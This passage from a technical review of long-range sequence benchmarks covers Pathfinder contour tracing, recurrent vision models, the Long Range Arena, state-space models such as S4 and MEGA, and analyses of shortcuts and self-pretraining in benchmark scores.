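Here $X$ is the filtered image, $W*$ means applying the 15-by-15 filter, and the Greek letters are learned weights. Neighbouring units suppress each other in the first line and excite each other in the second. The last term multiplies a unit's activity by its neighbours' activity, so it matters only where both are active, as on a dash with other dashes nearby. The gates control how much of the old value is kept. Versions without the additive or the multiplicative terms did worse than the full hGRU.

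Because every unit follows the same local rule, activity can start at a circle and pass from one aligned dash to the next. Each use of the filter carries information at most seven pixels in any direction, and each step uses it twice, so activity can travel about 14 pixels per step.

This explains why longer paths needed more steps. Linsley and colleagues trained hGRUs with four, six and eight steps. Four steps were enough for paths of 6 dashes, six steps for 9 dashes, and eight steps for 14 dashes. They tried no other numbers of steps, so the true minimums could be slightly lower, but the trend matches the human reaction times. The hGRU handles longer paths with the same weights at each step, while a feedforward network has to add layers, each with its own weights.

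### Following a contour or recognising an object

A viewer can also decide whether two points belong together by recognizing the object they lie on, instead of tracing a path between them. If two letters overlap, a reader can tell which strokes belong to the A because they know what an A looks like. *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* (Kim, Linsley and colleagues, 2019) introduces a second task, cluttered ABC, based on this idea. Each image shows two overlapping letters, warped and pixelated to make tracing the strokes unreliable, and the network must decide whether two markers lie on the same letter.

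One study compared four versions of a recurrent network: one with only horizontal connections, one with only top-down connections from higher layers to lower ones, one with both, and one with neither. The horizontal version solved Pathfinder but struggled with even the easiest letters. The top-down version solved the letters but got worse at Pathfinder as the paths grew longer. Only the version with both kinds of connection solved everything, and the one with neither struggled on both tasks.

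When Kim and colleagues kept the letters from touching, or drew them in different shades, none of the networks had much trouble. The difficulty therefore comes from the ambiguous places where strokes meet.

Kim and colleagues used far less data, 60,000 Pathfinder images per length with a tenth held out. The U-Net, which had solved 14-dash paths with 900,000 training images, now had trouble with them. The ResNet-50, which had failed in 2018, solved all three lengths, possibly because Kim and colleagues searched more widely, trying four learning rates with five random initializations each. The 2018 failure is therefore weak evidence that a 50-layer network can't learn the task.

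The study also had 648 people judge the images, half of them on each task, with about a second per image. People did well on both tasks, and their accuracy didn't drop significantly on the harder images. All three networks solved Pathfinder, but the recurrent horizontal network best predicted which images people found hard. On the hardest Pathfinder images, it accounted for 72% of the variation in human accuracy that a model could be expected to explain, compared with 43% for the ResNet-152 and 23% for the ResNet-50.

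### Training for more steps

If longer paths need more steps, training takes more memory, because the standard method stores the network's state at every step to send the error signal back through the steps. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020), Linsley, Ashok and colleagues could fit only six steps of the hGRU on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

An older method, recurrent back-propagation, avoids the storage. It assumes that the network's state eventually settles at a value $h^*$ that further steps leave unchanged:

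$$h^*=F(x,h^*,w)$$

where $F$ is the update, $x$ the image and $w$ the weights. The gradient can then be calculated from $h^*$ alone, so memory use stays the same however many steps the network takes.

The hGRU trained this way scored at most 0.71 on a version of Pathfinder where the network marks the pixels of the target path, compared with 0.98 for standard training. The score is the overlap between the marked and true pixels divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is perfect. The hGRU learned badly because it doesn't settle. A network trained for six steps traced the path correctly by step six, but the tracing had fallen apart by step 40.

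Linsley, Ashok and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages updates from amplifying differences between states, so that two slightly different states move closer together with each step and the network settles. With 20 steps, the penalty raised the score to 0.95 while using about half the memory of standard training. With 80 steps, the network scored above 0.90 on paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes, while the networks limited to six steps did poorly on paths of 20 and 25.

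Networks trained with the penalty on 14-dash paths also generalised better to paths of 20 and 25 dashes than networks trained without it, as one would expect if they had learned a local rule that they could keep applying. With filters only 3 pixels wide but 300 steps, the hGRU came close to its original score on 14 dashes, which also supports this interpretation.

Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026), in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, trained a recurrent network to trace short curves, using only a reward for correct answers, and found that it could also trace longer curves and group two-dimensional shapes. A built-in gate stopped activity from spreading into empty parts of the image, so the network didn't have to learn to do this. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that networks that look at one small region at a time and update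 a state can generalise to longer visual sequences than those in training.

### What happens when the image becomes a list

All of these networks work on a grid. To test sequence architectures on Pathfinder, researchers feed them the image's pixels row by row. If an image is $w$ pixels wide, the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ goes to position $rw+c$, counting from zero. The pixel to its right is one token later, and the pixel below it is $w$ tokens later.

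| Image size | Tokens | Distance to the pixel below | Attention comparisons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 32 | about 1 million |
| 128 by 128 | 16,384 | 128 | about 268 million |
| 256 by 256 | 65,536 | 256 | about 4.3 billion |

When a 128-by-128 image is read row by row, a horizontal line of ten pixels becomes ten consecutive tokens, while a vertical line of ten pixels is spread over 1,153 tokens. The last pixel of one row and the first pixel of the next are adjacent in the sequence but on opposite sides of the image.

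A two-dimensional convolution has the right neighbourhoods built in. Its filter covers a square patch, and it applies the same filter everywhere, so a pattern learned in one corner works in all the others. A sequence model has to discover several things from the yes-or-no answers alone:

- tokens 128 places apart are neighbours
- this relation matters as much as being one place apart
- the rule "next token means next pixel" breaks at the end of every row

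Only then can it start to trace anything. For comparison, the hGRU's 15-by-15 window would stretch over 1,807 tokens of a flattened 128-by-128 image.

A transformer that learns a separate code for every position starts with no information about which positions are close, so it would perform equally well if the pixels were shuffled in the same way for every image. An SSM with a fixed filter benefits from the regular spacing, because the pixel above is always exactly 128 steps back and one filter can pick it out everywhere.

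A recurrent network that reads the pixels once has to keep the row above in its state, which takes 128 bits if the pixels are only black or white. It also has to track which strokes belong together. The two arms of a U-shaped path look like separate strokes until the network reaches the bottom, so it must keep track of both, much as a network reading ListOps keeps track of unfinished operations.

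Flattened Pathfinder therefore requires a model both to recover the image's grid from the sequence and to follow the path, and a low score doesn't show which of these the model failed at. This matters when interpreting the original Long Range Arena comparison, in which every model failed to learn Path-X, the 128-by-128 version.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

*A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015) introduced sequential MNIST, the task of classifying handwritten digits pixel by pixel, as a test of long-range memory. Standard recurrent networks failed at the task, but the paper's IRNN, which starts training with a recurrent matrix that copies the state unchanged from step to step, classified 97% of the digits correctly.

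Two later networks did better on shuffled pixels. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) tested the uRNN, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of the state vector. *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2018) stacked six recurrent layers in which each unit feeds back only to itself. The table also lists the convolutional network and the GRU of Bai and colleagues for comparison.

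| Network | Pixels in order | Pixels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| IRNN | 97% | about 82% |
| uRNN | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| LSTM | 98.2% | 88% |
| GRU | 96.2% | 87.3% |
| IndRNN, six layers | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Convolutional | 99.0% | 97.2% |

The LSTM scores come from the uRNN experiments. In the IRNN experiments, the LSTM did worse on ordered pixels than the IRNN did on shuffled ones, which puts it below about 82%. The two groups' LSTM results on ordered pixels therefore differ by at least 16 points, more than most of the gaps between architectures in the table.

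Sequential CIFAR does the same with small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, frogs and ships. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each sequence has 1,024 steps, and each step usually carries red, green and blue values. The SSM of Gu and colleagues reached 91% accuracy, about the same as a larger two-dimensional ResNet.

In pixel-by-pixel classification, a model can gain accuracy by adding up evidence from individual pixels, whereas Pathfinder depends on how parts of the image relate to each other. A linear classifier, which gives each pixel a fixed weight for each digit and adds up the totals, gets roughly nine MNIST digits in ten right. A sequence model could do the same by keeping ten running totals and tracking its position in the sequence, without working out which pixels touch. In CIFAR, a patch of blue makes a ship more likely than a frog. Adding up pixels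 doesn't help on Pathfinder, because the dashes form the same kinds of arrangements in "yes" and "no" images.

Photographs and handwriting vary in ways that no one programmed, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images and CIFAR 50,000. A model has to cope with unfamiliar handwriting, odd lighting and unusual viewpoints, and with so few images it can easily overfit. Pathfinder contains one kind of object in one style, and its program can draw as many images as a researcher wants. Success on Pathfinder doesn't imply an ability to recognise things. The horizontal network of Kim and colleagues, for example, traced 14-dash paths but struggled with the easiest overlapping letters.

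## The Long Range Arena: one benchmark for comparing architectures

ListOps and Pathfinder began as separate tests with their own models and training methods, so nobody could rank architectures across both. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) combined a longer version of ListOps and a flattened version of Pathfinder with three tasks on real data, and compared eleven models trained on every task.

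### Why they built it

The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the input length, and by 2020 researchers had proposed many variants that need less. Most of the papers claimed that their models matched the standard transformer, but each tested on a different set of tasks, some of which hardly needed long inputs. Tay and colleagues point out that LSTM language models with attention rarely look back further than seven words, so predicting the next word well is weak evidence that a model can use distant information.

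Many papers also pretrained their models on large amounts of text before testing them, so readers couldn't tell how much of a good score came from the architecture and how much from the pretraining. Tay and colleagues left out pretraining for this reason, and because few groups could afford it. Every model starts from random weights and learns only from the task's labelled examples.

They set six requirements for the benchmark:

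- Every efficient transformer should be able to run the tasks. Some couldn't generate text token by token, so each task asks only for a label.
- The set-up should be simple, without pretraining or data augmentation.
- The tasks should be hard enough to leave room for improvement.
- The inputs should be long.
- The tasks should test different abilities, such as handling nested or spatial structure.
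- Researchers without industrial hardware should be able to run them.

### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Tokens | Answer | Synthetic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | nested list operations | up to 2,000 | one of ten digits | yes |
| Text | a film review, byte by byte | up to 4,000 | positive or negative | no |
| Retrieval | two scientific papers, byte by byte | 4,000 each | whether a citation links them | no |
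| Image | a small grey photograph | 1,024 | one of ten objects | only the reading order |
| Pathfinder | a 32-by-32 drawing | 1,024 | whether a path joins the circles | yes |
| Path-X | a 128-by-128 drawing | 16,384 | the same | yes |

Reading text byte by byte makes the input longer and the task harder, because the model has to assemble words from letters. Without pretraining, models score in the high 80s on the film reviews when they receive whole words and in the mid-60s when they receive characters. In the retrieval task, the model must compress each paper separately into a vector before comparing the two. In the image task, each of the 256 shades of grey is a separate symbol, so the model has to learn that shade 200 resembles shade 201.

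The Long Range Arena paper appears to misstate one of the ListOps operators. It lists them as MAX, MEAN, MEDIAN and SUM_MOD, but its example uses MIN: `[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3 ] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9, 2]]`, with the answer 5. Tay and colleagues followed the generation steps of Nangia and Bowman, whose operators include MIN but not MEAN. Among later papers, *Flexformer* (2026) lists MAX, MIN and MEDIAN, while Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeat MEAN in *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form*.

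The training sets are fairly small for synthetic data. *Flexformer* reports 96,000 examples for ListOps and 160,000 for Pathfinder, the latter less than a fifth of the number Linsley and colleagues used for the original Pathfinder.

### The first results

The eleven models were the standard transformer and ten variants that need less computation. Local Attention restricts each token's attention to its own block of the sequence. The Sparse Transformer, Longformer and BigBird allow selected longer connections. Linformer compresses the keys and values into a shorter list. The Performer and the Linear Transformer replace the softmax with a product of two functions, one of the queries and one of the keys. They can then multiply the keys by the values first, without building the full table of comparisons.

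For each task, all the models had the same number of layers, heads and dimensions. The table shows a selection of the test accuracies.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Transformer | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance |
| Local Attention | 15.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 41.5 | 66.6 | chance |
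| Sparse Transformer | 17.1 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 71.7 | chance |
| Reformer | 37.3 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 68.5 | chance |
| BigBird | 36.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 74.9 | chance |
| Linear Transformer | 16.1 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 75.3 | chance |
| Performer | 18.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 77.1 | chance |

No model did best on every task. BigBird had the highest average accuracy, 55.0%, but did not lead on any task and was hardly faster than the standard transformer. On 4,000-token reviews, the Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the transformer and used about a ninth of the memory.

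No model did better than guessing on Path-X, whether it was trained on the large images or on the small ones. Tay and colleagues found this intriguing because Path-X is essentially Pathfinder with longer inputs.

On ListOps, the models fell into two groups. Seven scored between 33.7% and 37.3%, and the other four scored between 15.8% and 18.0%. Tay and colleagues suggest that some ways of making attention more efficient suit hierarchical data better than others, and that the kernel-based models (the Performer and the Linear Transformer) may handle hierarchy poorly. But the other two low scorers, Local Attention and the Sparse Transformer, aren't kernel-based. They restrict which tokens can attend to each other, so the low scores need more than one explanation. A score of 37% also doesn't establish that the better group evaluated the nested operations at all.

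Tay and colleagues warned that their ranking was provisional because tuning each model separately could change both the best scores and the order. The set-up mattered a lot on the image task. Linformer reached 97% accuracy on the training images but 39% on the test images. Adding a small convolutional layer at the input of the standard transformer raised its test accuracy from 42% to 75%, because the layer gives the model information about which pixels are neighbours. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers testing a new model may reuse the published scores for comparison only if they keep the model size, do no pretraining and add no such spatial information.

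### Required attention span

To check that their tasks really involved distant tokens, Tay and colleagues defined a measure they called the required attention span. If a token at position $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to the token at position $j$, the span of one attention module over $n$ tokens is

$$\text{span}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}a_{ij}\,|i-j|$$

A token that puts 90% of its attention weight on its neighbour and 10% on a token 500 places away has an attention span, or weighted average distance, of 50.9. Tay and colleagues averaged the span over all the attention modules of their best standard transformer and 1,000 validation examples. The average was high on all the tasks they measured, and they took it as a rough guide to difficulty.

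Despite its name, the required attention span measures how far one trained model attends, and Tay and colleagues concede that a better model might need only shorter ranges. Attention can also have a large span without having learned anything, since spreading the weight evenly over $n$ tokens gives an average distance of about $n/3$.

### How S4 carries information over thousands of steps

The first large jump in scores came from the state-space model of Gu and colleagues, which they named S4. It treats the tokens as samples from a continuous signal $u(t)$ and starts from the equations

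$$x'(t)=Ax(t)+Bu(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)$$

where $x(t)$ is the state. To process actual tokens, S4 chooses a step size $\Delta$, the time between two samples, and converts the equations into a recurrence:

$$x_k=\bar A x_{k-1}+\bar B u_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

$$\bar A=\left(I-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right),\qquad \bar B=\left(I-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\Delta B$$

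The step size $\Delta$ sets how quickly an input fades from the state. Suppose the state is a single number and $A=-1$. With $\Delta=0.1$, $\bar A$ is about 0.905, and less than 0.005% of an input is left after 100 steps. With $\Delta=0.0001$, $\bar A$ is about 0.9999, and 20% is left after 16,000 steps.

Slow forgetting isn't enough, though, because one slowly fading number is just a running total. It can't show whether a large input arrived early or late. S4 therefore starts training with a particular matrix, called HiPPO:

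$$A_{nk}=-\begin{cases}\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n>k\\ n+1 & n=k\\ 0 & n<k\end{cases}$$

With this matrix, the numbers in the state act as the coefficients of a curve that approximates the whole input so far. The first coefficient captures the input's rough level, and later ones add detail. Each new token updates all the coefficients. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) showed that S4 uses Legendre polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions, on an exponentially warped time axis that gives the recent past more resolution than the distant past.

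For training, S4 unrolls the recurrence into a single convolution, as other state-space models with fixed matrices do. For an input of $L$ tokens, the convolution and its filter are

$$y=\bar K * u,\qquad \bar K=\left(C\bar B,\;C\bar A\bar B,\;\dots,\;C\bar A^{L-1}\bar B\right)$$

On Path-X the filter has 16,384 values. Once the model has the filter, a fast Fourier transform applies it to all positions at once, but calculating the filter directly takes thousands of successive multiplications by $\bar A$. This would be easy if $A$ were diagonal, with non-zero entries only on its main diagonal, because raising a diagonal matrix to a power only requires raising each diagonal entry to that power. Gu and colleagues found that converting HiPPO to diagonal form involves numbers as large as $2^{4N/3}$ for a state of size $N$, or more than $10^{25}$ when $N$ is 64, so a computer can't do the conversion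 accurately.

S4 splits HiPPO into a part that converts safely and a small correction, which a standard matrix identity handles separately. This made S4 up to 30 times faster than its predecessor and cut memory use by up to a factor of 400.

A full S4 layer runs many such state-space models side by side, mixes their outputs and applies a nonlinear function. On Path-X, the filters in the first layer learned to combine a few neighbouring rows of the image, while those in the last layer gathered information down whole columns. S4 had evidently recovered much of the image's two-dimensional layout from the flat list of pixels.

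Gu and colleagues tested how the starting matrix affects S4 by comparing HiPPO with random matrices on sequential CIFAR, letting training adjust them all. Every version fitted the training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 points. HiPPO therefore gave S4 a useful inductive bias.

### From 54 to 88 per cent

The original S4 paper reported an average accuracy of 80.5% across the benchmark and 88% on Path-X, where every earlier model had failed. Gu and colleagues later replaced these figures with 86.1% and 96.4%. They describe the changes to the settings as minor, but Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) report in *Mega* that the second version used larger models and better tuning. The score on film reviews rose by almost 11 points between versions, which supports Tay and colleagues' earlier warning about tuning.

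Ma and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their model, MEGA, first smooths the sequence with an exponential moving average,

$$y_t=\alpha x_t+(1-\alpha\delta)\,y_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are learned numbers between 0 and 1. Each smoothed token carries a fading trace of the ones before it. MEGA calculates its queries and keys from the smoothed tokens and its values from the original ones, so attention can compare whole neighbourhoods instead of single pixels or letters. Gates then decide how much of the result to keep. The moving average is a simple state-space model that doesn't need the HiPPO matrix. When Ma and colleagues removed it, accuracy on both the text and the image task fell sharply.

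| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance | 54.4 |
| Transformer, rerun by Ma and colleagues | 37.1 | 65.2 | 79.1 | 42.9 | 71.8 | chance | 59.2 |
| S4, first version | 58.4 | 76.0 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| S4, updated | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
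| MEGA | 63.1 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 88.2 |

The averages aren't quite comparable, because the transformer averages leave out Path-X and the others include it. On the five tasks other than Path-X, the updated S4 averages 84.0% and MEGA 86.3%. The rerun transformer gained nearly 22 points on retrieval, so some of the gap to S4 on that task came from a weak baseline.

Full attention over 16,384 tokens takes a lot of compute and memory, so Ma and colleagues also tested a version of MEGA that attends only within fixed chunks. It averaged 85.7% accuracy, trained 5.5 times as fast as a standard transformer on the text task and used 13% of the memory. Information can still pass between chunks through the moving average.

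*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) simplified S4 by replacing its many small state-space models with one larger one. The resulting model, S5, averaged 87.4% and scored 98.5% on Path-X. Diagonal matrices also worked, provided their entries were complex numbers. *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026) collects Path-X scores of 89.7% to 92.8% for such models and notes that S4D-Real, which is restricted to real numbers, fails the task.

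A complex entry makes a filter oscillate as it fades, while a real entry between 0 and 1 makes it fade without oscillating. Oscillation probably helps a filter pick out pixels at regular intervals, such as those in one column. But MEGA solved Path-X using only real entries, so a model that also has attention can solve the task without oscillation.

### What researchers concluded

These results made long sequences look like a strength of state-space models and a weakness of transformers. *W4S4* (2025) says that S4 matched or exceeded transformers on the benchmark and solved Path-X. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes a strong revival of recurrent networks after several years in which transformers dominated, and lists state-space models as one cause. *Preconditioned Attention* (March 2026) still introduced the benchmark by saying that transformers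 often struggle with long-range dependencies.

Ma and colleagues attributed this to attention's weak inductive bias. Attention makes few assumptions about which tokens belong together, so it has to learn this from the data. A moving average or an S4 filter has a built-in assumption that nearby tokens are related, or that the same relation holds at every position.

The evidence supports this conclusion for small models trained from scratch under particular settings, but less so for transformers in general. The comparisons also didn't hold model size constant. For the image task, the 2020 transformers had three layers with a feed-forward width of 128, while S4 had six layers and 3.6 million weights. In the S4 paper's own test on Wikipedia text, a transformer of about the same size predicted the next word slightly better than S4, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.51 against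 20.95.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the Long Range Arena, often to study one change to an architecture. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) used it to test how much of an S5 model's state can be removed. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) retrained S4 with two to eight layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. One Pathfinder run took 30 to 60 hours on a graphics card, and one ListOps run took 5 to 10, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the benchmark need little compute.

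Many papers now leave out Path-X, and some leave out other tasks too. *Preconditioned Attention* describes the suite as having five tasks. *Naju* (2026), which introduces a new state-space model, also uses five, and notes that the published S4 scores are still higher on the image task and Pathfinder, though under a different training recipe. *FLARE* (2025) presents a model built for unordered points in space and compares it only with other attention models, arguing that many of the leading models depend on the tokens having a one-dimensional order.

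*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows where newer state-space models perform worse than older ones. S4 and the LRU, a simplified linear recurrent network, apply the same update at every token, whereas the update in Mamba, S7 and the paper's PD-SSM depends on the token.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
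| S4 | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| LRU | 60.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 95.1 |
| Mamba | 38.0 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| S7 | 63.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| PD-SSM | 61.0 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 70.4 | 62.6 |

The models with a fixed update lead by about 20 points or more on the two image tasks, where the pixel above the current one is always the same number of steps back. On text and retrieval, S7 and PD-SSM do about as well as S4 and the LRU, and on ListOps they do slightly better. Mamba, the best known of the newer designs, scores about the same on ListOps as the 2020 transformers. Averaging over the five tasks would hide this pattern and put S7 and PD-SSM about ten points below S4.

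Scores on ListOps have barely moved since S4. MEGA reached 63.1% in 2022, and S7's 63.8% is the highest in any of these comparisons. In the 2026 version of *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues report 61.6% for their linear recurrent network and 62.2% for S5. Zhang and colleagues report 60.4% for Converter, which replaces attention with an operation borrowed from graph networks. The best models score about 90% or more on the other tasks.

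ListOps scores collect at two levels, one near 37% and one near 60%, and Converter's results suggest a possible reason. Zhang and colleagues changed only how their model receives information about position. It scored 36.4% with no position code, 37.5% with fixed waves, 39.8% with a learned code, and 60.4% with a two-layer GRU, which reads the sequence in order. Reading in order, with a state that changes at each token, may explain the gap between the two levels. In *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence* (2026), a GRU also did better on ListOps than the paper's new linear recurrence, possibly because the GRU's nonlinear update is more flexible.

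Mamba also reads in order and still scored 38%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Neural networks can also score above 60% on long expressions. The tree-building model of Havrylov and colleagues stayed close to its 99% accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000 tokens, although its training data were different.

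## What the scores were measuring: shortcuts, short-range cues and training recipes

On the long version of ListOps, the transformers of 2020 scored either about 17% or about 36%, and the best models since then have reached only a little above 60%. Guessing without evaluating the expressions can produce either of the lower scores. Several groups have since rerun parts of the Long Range Arena to find out what a model has to do to reach a given score, and how much of the score depends on how the model was trained.

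### Guessing from the outermost operator

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, counted the answers in the long ListOps data. The ten digits are equally common as answers in the original dataset, but not in the long one. Always answering 0 is right about 17% of the time, as is always answering 9. Using only the outermost operator, and answering 0 for MIN, 4 for MEDIAN and 9 for MAX, is right about 36% of the time.

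Simple probability explains the bias. A list of $k$ random digits has a maximum of 9 unless every digit is something else, so

$$P(\text{MAX}=9)=1-0.9^{k}$$

MAX returns 9 for 41% of lists of five random digits and 65% of lists of ten, and MIN returns 0 equally often. The median tends to fall in the middle of the range, and 4 is probably more common than 5 because the program rounds a median of 4.5 down. A sum modulo 10 is equally likely to be any digit if at least one item in the list is random.

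The 17% and 36% scores are consistent if each operator is outermost in a quarter of the expressions. Always answering 9 then scores 17% if about 58% of the MAX expressions come to 9, which is roughly the share expected for the maximum of eight random digits. If the same share of MIN expressions can be guessed correctly, along with a little under 20% of MEDIAN expressions and 10% of the sums, the average across the four operators is 36%.

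Tay and colleagues suggested that the higher-scoring models of 2020 had a kind of attention better suited to hierarchical data. A simpler explanation, based on the label counts, is that seven of the eleven models learned to use the first operator in the input and the other four did not. Mamba's 38% is barely above the level of the higher-scoring group.

The models that score 63% do more than give fixed answers. Miralles-González and colleagues broke down one such transformer's answers by outermost operator and found that it was still guessing on the sums. It did much better than the fixed answers on MIN, MAX and MEDIAN, apparently by learning when to choose a digit above or below its default. If it got a tenth of the sums right, it must have got about 81% of the rest right. A model that guessed on the sums and evaluated everything else perfectly would score 77.5%.

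The sums are the strictest test because every item matters. In `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, the answer is 9 whatever the inner list evaluates to. If MAX were a sum, an error of one in the inner list would make the answer wrong. A model that fails on the sums may still evaluate inner lists roughly, but its score doesn't establish that it evaluates them exactly. Accuracy on the sums alone would distinguish evaluating from guessing much better than overall accuracy does. Miralles-González and colleagues couldn't say how much of the 63% comes from patterns in nearby tokens.

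### How far a network needs to see

To find out how much the tasks depend on distant tokens, the same group trained convolutional networks that can't connect tokens far apart. With a filter $K$ tokens wide, each layer extends the receptive field by $\lfloor K/2 \rfloor$ tokens on either side. The networks had four layers for the two text tasks and six for the others. After the last layer, each network averaged the vectors from all positions and classified the average.

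| Filter width | Reach per layer | Image | Pathfinder | Text | Retrieval | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 45.2 |
| 11 | 5 | 64.5 | 51.6 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 50.6 |
| 31 | 15 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 52.9 |
| 61 | 30 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 85.4 | 89.0 | 52.7 |
| MEGA | whole input | 90.4 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 63.1 |

The text tasks require almost no long-range context. With 5-token filters and four layers, the output at each position depends on only 17 bytes, about three words, yet the network comes within 1.5 points of MEGA on film reviews of up to 4,000 bytes. Presumably it detects words that indicate sentiment and averages the evidence. Miralles-González and colleagues suggest that assembling bytes into words is enough for most examples.

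On ListOps, the same narrow filter scores 45%, which beats every transformer from 2020. Widening the filter from 11 tokens to 61 adds only two more points, so closing the remaining ten-point gap to MEGA seems to require something other than wider filters.

Pathfinder behaves differently. In a flattened 32-by-32 image, each pixel is 32 tokens from the one below it. A filter of length 31 reaches 15 tokens per layer, so the network needs three of its six layers to connect adjacent rows, and its accuracy stays at chance. A filter of length 61 connects adjacent rows in two layers and can connect pixels about five rows apart over all six. Accuracy rises to 72%, still far below MEGA's 96%. The full-attention transformer of 2020 scored 71.4%, so it may not have been tracing whole paths either.

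Given this result, a high score on the text tasks is very weak evidence that a model can capture distant dependencies. The result is less conclusive about how S4 and MEGA work, because they could be using distant tokens on tasks that don't require it, and on Pathfinder the short filters leave 24 points unexplained. The filters also limit only which tokens can interact, while the final average still combines evidence from the whole input.

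Zimerman and Wolf (2023) point out in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers* that successful long-range layers connect distant tokens by combining many local links, so a preference for nearby tokens can help with distant ones. The hGRU traced long curves this way, using a 15-pixel window over many steps. A short filter fails on Pathfinder partly because six layers are too few to combine enough local links.

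The division between tasks still shows up in new work. *WaveSSM* (2026) presents a state-space model that beats S4 on ListOps, text, retrieval and images, the four tasks on which short filters do fairly well. Some versions of WaveSSM failed on Pathfinder, and none could run Path-X. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between strong locality and very long-range dependencies. The two losses are on the tasks most likely to need distant information, which a count of four wins out of six would not show.

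### Practising on the inputs first

The benchmark's rules forbade pretraining, to keep outside data from confusing the comparison. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) avoided outside data by pretraining on the same training set used for the task itself, a method they call self-pretraining. The network first learns to fill in hidden parts of each training input, then keeps its weights and trains on the labels. Amos and colleagues hid half of the pixels in the image tasks, 15% of the bytes in the text tasks and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. Pretraining the network to predict each next token instead of filling gaps worked about equally well.

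They first kept the 2020 model sizes, then tried larger transformers with rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. In the last column, chance on Path-X counts as 50%.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | chance | 53.7 |
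| Same size, self-pretrained | 59.8 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger, rotary, from scratch | 47.9 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Larger, rotary, self-pretrained | 61.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4, from scratch | 59.6 | 86.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 61.3 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 96.9 | 86.8 |

A plain transformer of the original size gained nearly 28 points on average without a single new example. The larger one matched S4.

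Self-pretraining added only 12 points to the average, which larger models and the rotary code had already raised from 53.7% to 74.3%. The from-scratch score on Path-X is puzzling, because the table gives 84.7% but an appendix reports that transformers trained from scratch never got past 52% on the training images. The appendix may be describing the smaller transformers. If the larger model had also been at chance on Path-X, its from-scratch average would be 68.5%, and pretraining would account for nearly 18 points.

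Self-pretraining also helped state-space models on the hardest version of the task, PathX-256, which has 65,536 tokens. S4 scored 67.8% when trained from scratch and 87.1% after self-pretraining. There is no transformer score for comparison, because attention over that many tokens needed too much computation. Even on Path-X, Amos and colleagues had to split the sequence into blocks of 4,096 tokens, each attending only to itself and its neighbours.

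Self-pretraining adds a training stage, so the gain might come from the extra computation. A control experiment fixed the total number of epochs (passes through the training data) and varied how many went to pretraining. On images, a transformer trained on labels for all 150 epochs scored 75.0%, and one trained to fill in pixels for the first 30 scored 84.5%. On film reviews, the figures were 79.1% and 90.2%. S4 gained two points on the reviews and nothing on the images.

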